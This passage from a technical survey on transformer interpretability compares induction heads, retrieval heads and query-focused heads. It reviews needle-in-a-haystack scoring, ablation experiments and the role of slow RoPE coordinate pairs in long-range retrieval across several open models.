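An ordinary language model converts its final vector into next-token probabilities through one output matrix. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a second route, which points to an earlier position and copies the token there. It forms a query from the final vector at the current position and keys from the final vectors at earlier ones, and compares them without rotation. The model's prediction is

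p = (1 − λ) p_vocabulary + λ p_copy,

where the model computes λ anew at each position.

Ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads, defined as heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3 on 64 random tokens repeated once. Copy-paste models of the same size had 4, and usually one head with sharp attention did most of the induction. The copy-paste models still copied better. With 1,024 random tokens repeated once, the ordinary full-attention model had a loss of 13.8 on the second copy, worse than the 10.8 from guessing uniformly, while its copy-paste counterpart predicted the tokens almost perfectly.

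Rotation could contribute to this gap, because matches in the ordinary model's heads may weaken with distance while the pointer's don't. Godey and Artzi have evidence for another cause of the models' general improvement. The output matrix discards over 99% of the size of the gradient, which is used to update the earlier layers, and the pointer gives the gradient a second path to those layers. When they blocked this path, most of the benefit disappeared. They did not separate the effects of gradient and rotation on long-distance copying.

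The pointer replaces the induction head but not the previous-token head, because its keys identify the preceding token only if an earlier layer has written that information. Copy-paste models should therefore still need previous-token heads, even with fewer induction heads. Counting both kinds of head in the same models would test this.

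## Retrieval heads and their relation to induction heads

In research on long contexts, a retrieval head attends to the passage a model needs, perhaps tens of thousands of tokens back, while the model copies it into its answer. Researchers find these heads with a test very different from the repeated random tokens used to find induction heads, so it isn't obvious whether retrieval heads are induction heads working at long range or a separate group.

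### The needle test and the copy score

The needle-in-a-haystack test hides a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used it to score every head in models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families. At each step of the answer, they checked where the head's attention was highest. If it was highest on a token in the needle, and the model wrote that same token next, the head had copied it. The copy score is

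|g ∩ k| / |k|,

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of tokens the head copied.

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", with one token per word, and the model repeats it correctly. Just before the model writes "sandwich", "Dolores" and "Park", one head attends most to that same word in the needle. Before each of the other three words, it attends most to the first token of the input. The head has copied three of the six tokens, so its score is 0.5. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 trials, with contexts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. About 3 to 6% of heads met this threshold, and 45 to 73% scored zero.

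This test resembles induction because it measures attention just before the model writes each token. When the model is about to write "Park", the head forms its query at the last word written, "Dolores". To score, it has to attend to "Park" in the needle, the token after the earlier "Dolores", as an induction head would. An induction head would have more trouble with "sandwich" and "Dolores", because they follow "a" and "in", which occur thousands of times in a long haystack. A head that scores well on the whole needle therefore has to match more than one preceding token or use the question to find the right passage.

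### The first masking experiments

Wu and colleagues then masked (ablated) heads. When they masked the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, every model they tested scored below 50 on the needle test. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. In Mistral-7B, masking retrieval heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. Masking them hurt reasoning when the model wrote out its steps, which requires going back to the problem statement, but hardly affected answers the model gave directly from its own knowledge.

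With a few retrieval heads masked, the model retrieved only part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. As more were masked, it produced fluent but made-up answers. The unmasked model also sometimes made up an answer, and when it did, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

Retrieval heads seem to exist before a model learns to handle long texts. Wu and colleagues found that copy scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with those in its chat or long-context versions, but scores from different model families correlated below 0.1. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) also reports that models with 128 coordinates per head had an average of four retrieval heads after pretraining and seven after continued pretraining, including all the original ones. A model could therefore build long-range retrieval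 on copying heads it already has.

Wu and colleagues regarded retrieval heads as different from induction heads. In their view, induction heads infer a rule from repeated patterns, while retrieval heads redirect information from the context to the output. They did not measure how many heads belong to both groups.

### Retrieval without literal copying

The copy score misses any head that finds the right passage without quoting it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how much attention the question pays to the passage that answers it. For a question q and a set D of relevant tokens, a head's score is

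(1/|q|) Σ A(t → d),

summed over every question token t and every d in D, where A(t → d) is the attention from t to d. They averaged this over about 70 questions on long chat histories.

In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also among the top 32 by copy score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 copying heads caused a much smaller decline. This is surprising because the copying heads were selected using the needle test. One possible explanation is that many heads can copy the next word once the model has found the passage, but fewer can find the passage from the question.

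*DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why retrieval fails as contexts grow. Its prompts list the edges of a graph and ask the model to follow a path from one node to another. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the list grew to 32,000 tokens. The query-focused heads still ranked the correct edge in their top 5% in most steps, but the share of attention it received fell sharply. This dilution would occur if the correct edge's attention score stayed a constant amount above the others as the list grew, as happens with the previous token's score in a previous-token head.

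To counter this dilution, Ye and colleagues find the tokens these heads rank highest at each step and add log β to those tokens' scores in every head, which multiplies their weight relative to other tokens by β. This improved results on two long-context benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms at 128,000 tokens, without any training.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) tried to strengthen retrieval through training. For each prompt, one response was generated with the normal model and another with its retrieval heads masked, and the model was trained to prefer the first. The prompts averaged only 64 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's average score on a long-context benchmark at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.40 to 48.68. When the same number of other heads were masked instead to generate the second response, the score rose to 47.19, so about a third of the gain doesn't depend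 on choosing retrieval heads. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 44.73 to 45.62, and masking random heads did slightly better, at 45.86.

### Comparing the definitions

The three scores examine a head at different moments.

| | Induction head | Copy-score retrieval head | Query-focused head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Repeated random tokens | Quoting a needle | Questions about real documents |
| Query comes from | Current token | Last token of the unfinished answer | Every token of the question |
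| Attention should land on | Token after an earlier occurrence of the current token | Token the model writes next | Any token in the relevant passage |
| Usual distance in the test | Tens to hundreds of tokens | Up to 50,000 tokens | Tens of thousands of tokens |

When a model quotes a passage, the next token it writes is also the token after the match, so the first two definitions require largely the same behavior. A query-focused head can meet the third definition by attending to a word from the question, to the answer, or to anything else in the passage.

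In 2024, *RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) was already treating induction heads as retrieval heads to reduce the memory that a model needs for stored keys and values. It used repeated random tokens to select the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores, plus the 1% that attended most to an earlier copy of the current token. These heads kept the whole context, and the rest kept only about the last 4,000 tokens. On a question-answering benchmark, the model scored 46.9% with full memory, 45.5% with these heads protected and 40.7% with random heads protected. The model therefore relies mostly on the protected heads to use distant context. But they make up 15% of all heads, about three times the share that pass the copy test, so the result doesn't show that the protected heads and the heads that pass the test are the same.

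Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the relation directly in *HeadMem*. They stored a document's keys before any question was given, then ran the model on the question alone and compared the resulting queries with the stored keys. In each model, they selected the 16 heads that put the most attention on the answer. For each question word that also occurred in the document, they recorded the share of attention that went to the position right after it in the document. The share expected by chance is about 0.05%.

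| Model | 16 retrieval heads | All other heads | Rank correlation between retrieval and induction scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.99% | 0.38% | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.78% | 0.19% | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29% | 0.24% | 0.28 |

As a group, the retrieval heads in Llama and Mistral behave like induction heads. Qwen's retrieval heads attend to the matching word itself, which gets 7.01% of their attention, compared with 0.31% in other heads. On repeated random tokens, their average induction score is 0.009, lower than the 0.039 of Qwen's other heads.

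The overlap in Llama is partial too. Its 16 retrieval heads have an average prefix-matching score of 0.195, so at least six must fall below the cutoff of 0.3 that Crosbie and Shutova used. The correlation of 0.70 covers all 1,024 heads, most of which neither retrieve nor do induction, so it doesn't show how many heads do both. The selection method may also favor word matching, because there is little else to match when a question is read without its document.

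### Choosing among earlier occurrences

A long text usually contains many earlier copies of the current token, so a copying head has to select one. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, examined this selection in Mistral-7B on four novels. He looked at which earlier occurrence of the current token each head attended to, and used the token that followed it to predict the model's next token. He selected the 16 heads that predicted best and called them "reader heads". Thirteen of the 16 were the same on both halves of the data, all in layers 15 to 22. Oskin regards them as the retrieval heads described by Wu and colleagues, although he identified them by their predictions rather than their copy scores.

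He compared the heads' choices with a simple rule that picks the occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it. The heads and the rule picked the same occurrence about half the time. In another 10% of cases, only the heads' choice gave the right prediction. In about four-fifths of those cases, the token before the occurrence the heads chose differed from the token before the current one. After "said the", for example, the heads used "said my convict to the sergeant" from hundreds of tokens earlier. The heads must be using some information about the scene or the people in it that a comparison of the last few tokens doesn't capture.

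The same heads also respond to longer matches. One of them gives the token after a one-token match about 21 times its average attention at that distance, and the token after a two-token match 176 times. All 13 shared heads show some increase of this kind. Because these heads match both tokens and content, Oskin's comparison doesn't separate heads that do one from heads that do the other. The later induction heads that Saanum and colleagues studied in Qwen2.5 also use wider context.

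"Long-range" is also relative here, since when the heads beat the rule, the median distance to the chosen occurrence was 72 tokens in one half of the data and 127 in the other. At much greater distances, the question and the passage seem to need words in common. Mistral answered about nine in ten questions about an item 32,000 tokens back when the question named the item, but almost none when the question only described it. When the item was 1,000 tokens back, Mistral answered at least nine in ten of the questions that only described it. The content that guides the choice between two copies of "the" may therefore not be enough to find a distant passage when no word matches.

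### Whether retrieval heads read the previous-token tag

In the replication that Olsson and colleagues published, K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction heads' QK circuits. Retrieval heads share the copying behavior, but this doesn't show that they depend on the same input, because two heads can copy in the same way and still compute their keys from different inputs.

Ma and colleagues' measurements offer indirect evidence. They computed scores from queries and keys before rotation, so the scores contain no information about offsets. A head can then favor the token after "Dolores" only if that token's key reflects the word "Dolores". A previous-token tag would do this, but ordinary word associations might too, since "Park" could have a key that suits "Dolores" because the words often occur together. Llama's retrieval heads still show an induction pattern on random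 tokens, which rule out such associations, but Ma and colleagues ran that test with rotation on.

They also split the scores of Llama's two strongest retrieval heads, both in layer 2, into interactions between features. On the question side, the leading feature usually represented the current word. On the document side, the leading feature typically appeared right after that word about 14 times as often as expected by chance. These features resemble the "Mary" and "token after 'Mary'" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

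The tag must come from a layer before these heads. The layer-14 head that mattered most in Li's ablations of the closely related Llama-3-8B comes too late to supply it to heads in layer 2. The previous-token head in layer 0, which wasn't critical for induction, might supply the tag to these early retrieval heads, but nobody has tested this.

Oskin traced the likely inputs of Mistral's reader heads from the weights, using a broader set of 248 heads. For 167 of them, the earlier head with the strongest connection to their keys was in layer 0 or 1. Those earlier heads gave the previous token 49% of their attention on average, compared with 1.8% for heads in general. K-composition would predict this pattern, but the evidence comes from weights alone, and Oskin did not ablate any heads.

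None of these studies directly tested whether retrieval heads still attend to the needle when the previous-token heads are disabled. Whether retrieval heads depend on previous-token heads may differ between models. Qwen's retrieval heads attend to the matching word itself, which requires no previous-token tag. Some later step must then lead from that word to the answer, perhaps through a pointer or through other heads that copy.

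### The base and the number of retrieval heads

Bayram (2026) asked in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* whether RoPE interferes with these heads. The needle was a passphrase of five random characters, hidden in passages from old books. Bayram used a quicker test than the copy score, counting a head as a retrieval head if its attention was highest on the needle at the point where the answer should begin in more than 10% of trials.

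| Model | Base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

Among these four models, a larger base doesn't go with fewer retrieval heads. OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 share a base, yet one has almost twice as many retrieval heads as the other, so something besides the base has a large effect. The two Llama models also differ in training data and tokenizer, and the longest prompts, at 8,192 tokens, may have lowered the count in Llama-2 because Meta trained it on sequences of 4,096 tokens. These results are evidence that raising the base doesn't greatly reduce the number of retrieval heads, but they can't show whether it has a small effect in either direction.

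Masking all 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads that had failed the test left it at 1.00. In Qwen, masking 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy only to 0.58, and masking random heads again had no effect. An answer counts as correct only if all five characters are right, so a modest loss of copying ability can produce a large drop in accuracy.

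Bayram also tracked retrieval heads through 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2's pretraining. The count stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion tokens, then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449. About 100 already existed at the earliest checkpoint, at 84 billion tokens, so the checkpoints don't show the first retrieval heads forming. The later jump is unlikely to be the basic induction circuit forming, because induction heads appear much earlier in the models whose training researchers have studied.

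The figures are also hard to reconcile with the finished model, which has 87 retrieval heads by the same test. Either the last stage of training removed most of them or the counts are not comparable. The jump comes from a single training run, and a count that changes this much is weak evidence of when retrieval becomes possible.

### Removing the slow pairs

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, gave the first causal evidence that retrieval heads depend on slow pairs. They began with a small attention model that had to look up values by keys placed at varying positions. With RoPE, the model put little weight on the fast coordinates, and removing them had little effect. Without RoPE, this difference between coordinates disappeared.

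They then gave three language models 20 documents and a question that only one document answered. They selected heads that sent more than half their attention from the question and answer back to the documents, and masked some of the 128 coordinates in each head. The table shows average accuracy with the answer in the first, tenth or last document.

| Model | Intact | Fastest 32 masked | Slowest 16 masked | Slowest 32 masked |
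|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 53.4% | 27.7% | 15.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 46.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 56.5% | 19.9% | 0.6% |

In Llama, the effect of masking the slowest 16 coordinates depended strongly on the distance between the answer and the question. Accuracy fell from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, but rose slightly, from 48.6% to 52.0%, when it was in the last one, next to the question. OLMo showed a similar pattern. Qwen did about equally badly at all three positions, so its slow coordinates must matter at shorter distances too.

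Bayram repeated the experiment with more controls. In OLMo-2, he set coordinates to zero in the 30 strongest retrieval heads at once, with the needle halfway through a 4,096-token prompt. The table gives the share of passphrases the model recalled.

| Coordinates set to zero, out of 128 | Slowest | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
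| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Removing the 32 slowest coordinates cut recall from 1.00 to about 0.18, while removing 32 random ones left it at 0.98. Bayram also tried removing the 16 fastest coordinates and the 16 with the largest query weights. Neither change affected recall, nor did removing the slowest 16 from other heads in the same layers. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.9%. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the slowest 16 had a larger effect, reducing recall to 0.31 and raising perplexity by about 10%.

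Slow pairs matter here for the same reason as in an induction head. Over the roughly 2,000 tokens back to the needle, the 16 slowest pairs at OLMo-2's RoPE base turn by at most about 6 degrees, while the fastest pair completes more than 300 full turns.

### How much depends on the detector

Bayram compared his quick test with a stricter copy score, which measures attention back to the needle as the model reads the correct answer token by token. In OLMo-2, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.54. Of the heads on either score's list of top heads, 47% were on both lists in OLMo-2 and 22% were on both in Qwen.

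The scores may agree only weakly because they measure different steps. Before the answer starts, a head has to use the question to find the passphrase. Once the model has written the first characters, another head can find the next character by matching those already written, much as an induction head would. The quick test measures only the first step, so it could miss many of the heads most similar to induction heads.

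The choice of detector can matter a lot, as it did in Mistral-7B. When Bayram removed slow coordinates from half of the heads selected by the quick test, recall fell by only 0.14. The same change in the control heads, which were supposed to have no role in retrieval, reduced recall to zero. When he used the copy score to select heads instead, removing their slow coordinates eliminated recall, and the controls had no effect. The result for slow coordinates therefore still holds with a different detector, though with one random seed, but the list of selected heads changes.

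Ma and colleagues' list for Llama is incomplete too. Masking their 16 retrieval heads reduced the score on a long-context benchmark from 82.5 to 54.4, compared with a median of 79.3 for random sets from the same layers. But some random sets lowered it as much, because they included one of two heads in layer 8 that the detector had missed. Masking just one of these heads lowered the score by 17 points.

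### What the shared use of slow pairs implies

The induction heads in Fittschen and colleagues' small model matched tokens mainly on slow pairs, and retrieval heads in much larger models fail without slow pairs. This suggests that both kinds of head handle varying distances in the same way. It is much weaker evidence that they belong to the same circuit, since any head that has to match content at varying distances would benefit from slow pairs.

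Zeroing coordinates also doesn't show what the slow pairs were doing. The slow pairs help create attention sinks and suppress distant tokens that the fast pairs favor by chance, so a retrieval head that lost these functions might fail even if it could still match content.

Oskin tested whether slow pairs are enough. In Mistral-7B, he kept only the 15 slowest of the 64 pairs in every key more than 1,024 tokens back. The model still found all 38 needles, and its loss on ordinary text rose by 0.032. When he kept the 15 fastest pairs instead, the loss rose by 6.85 and the model found none of 30 needles. Attention to the sink had also almost disappeared, so the model could have failed because it lost the match or because it lost the sink. The first result is better evidence that slow pairs carry the match. In another test, Oskin placed every distant token at the same position, and the model still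 found every needle.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are the best reason not to infer a common circuit from this. In Chiang and Yogatama's tests, its retrieval depended on slow coordinates at least as heavily as that of the other two models. But the retrieval heads that Ma and colleagues found in this model attend to the matching word rather than the token after it.
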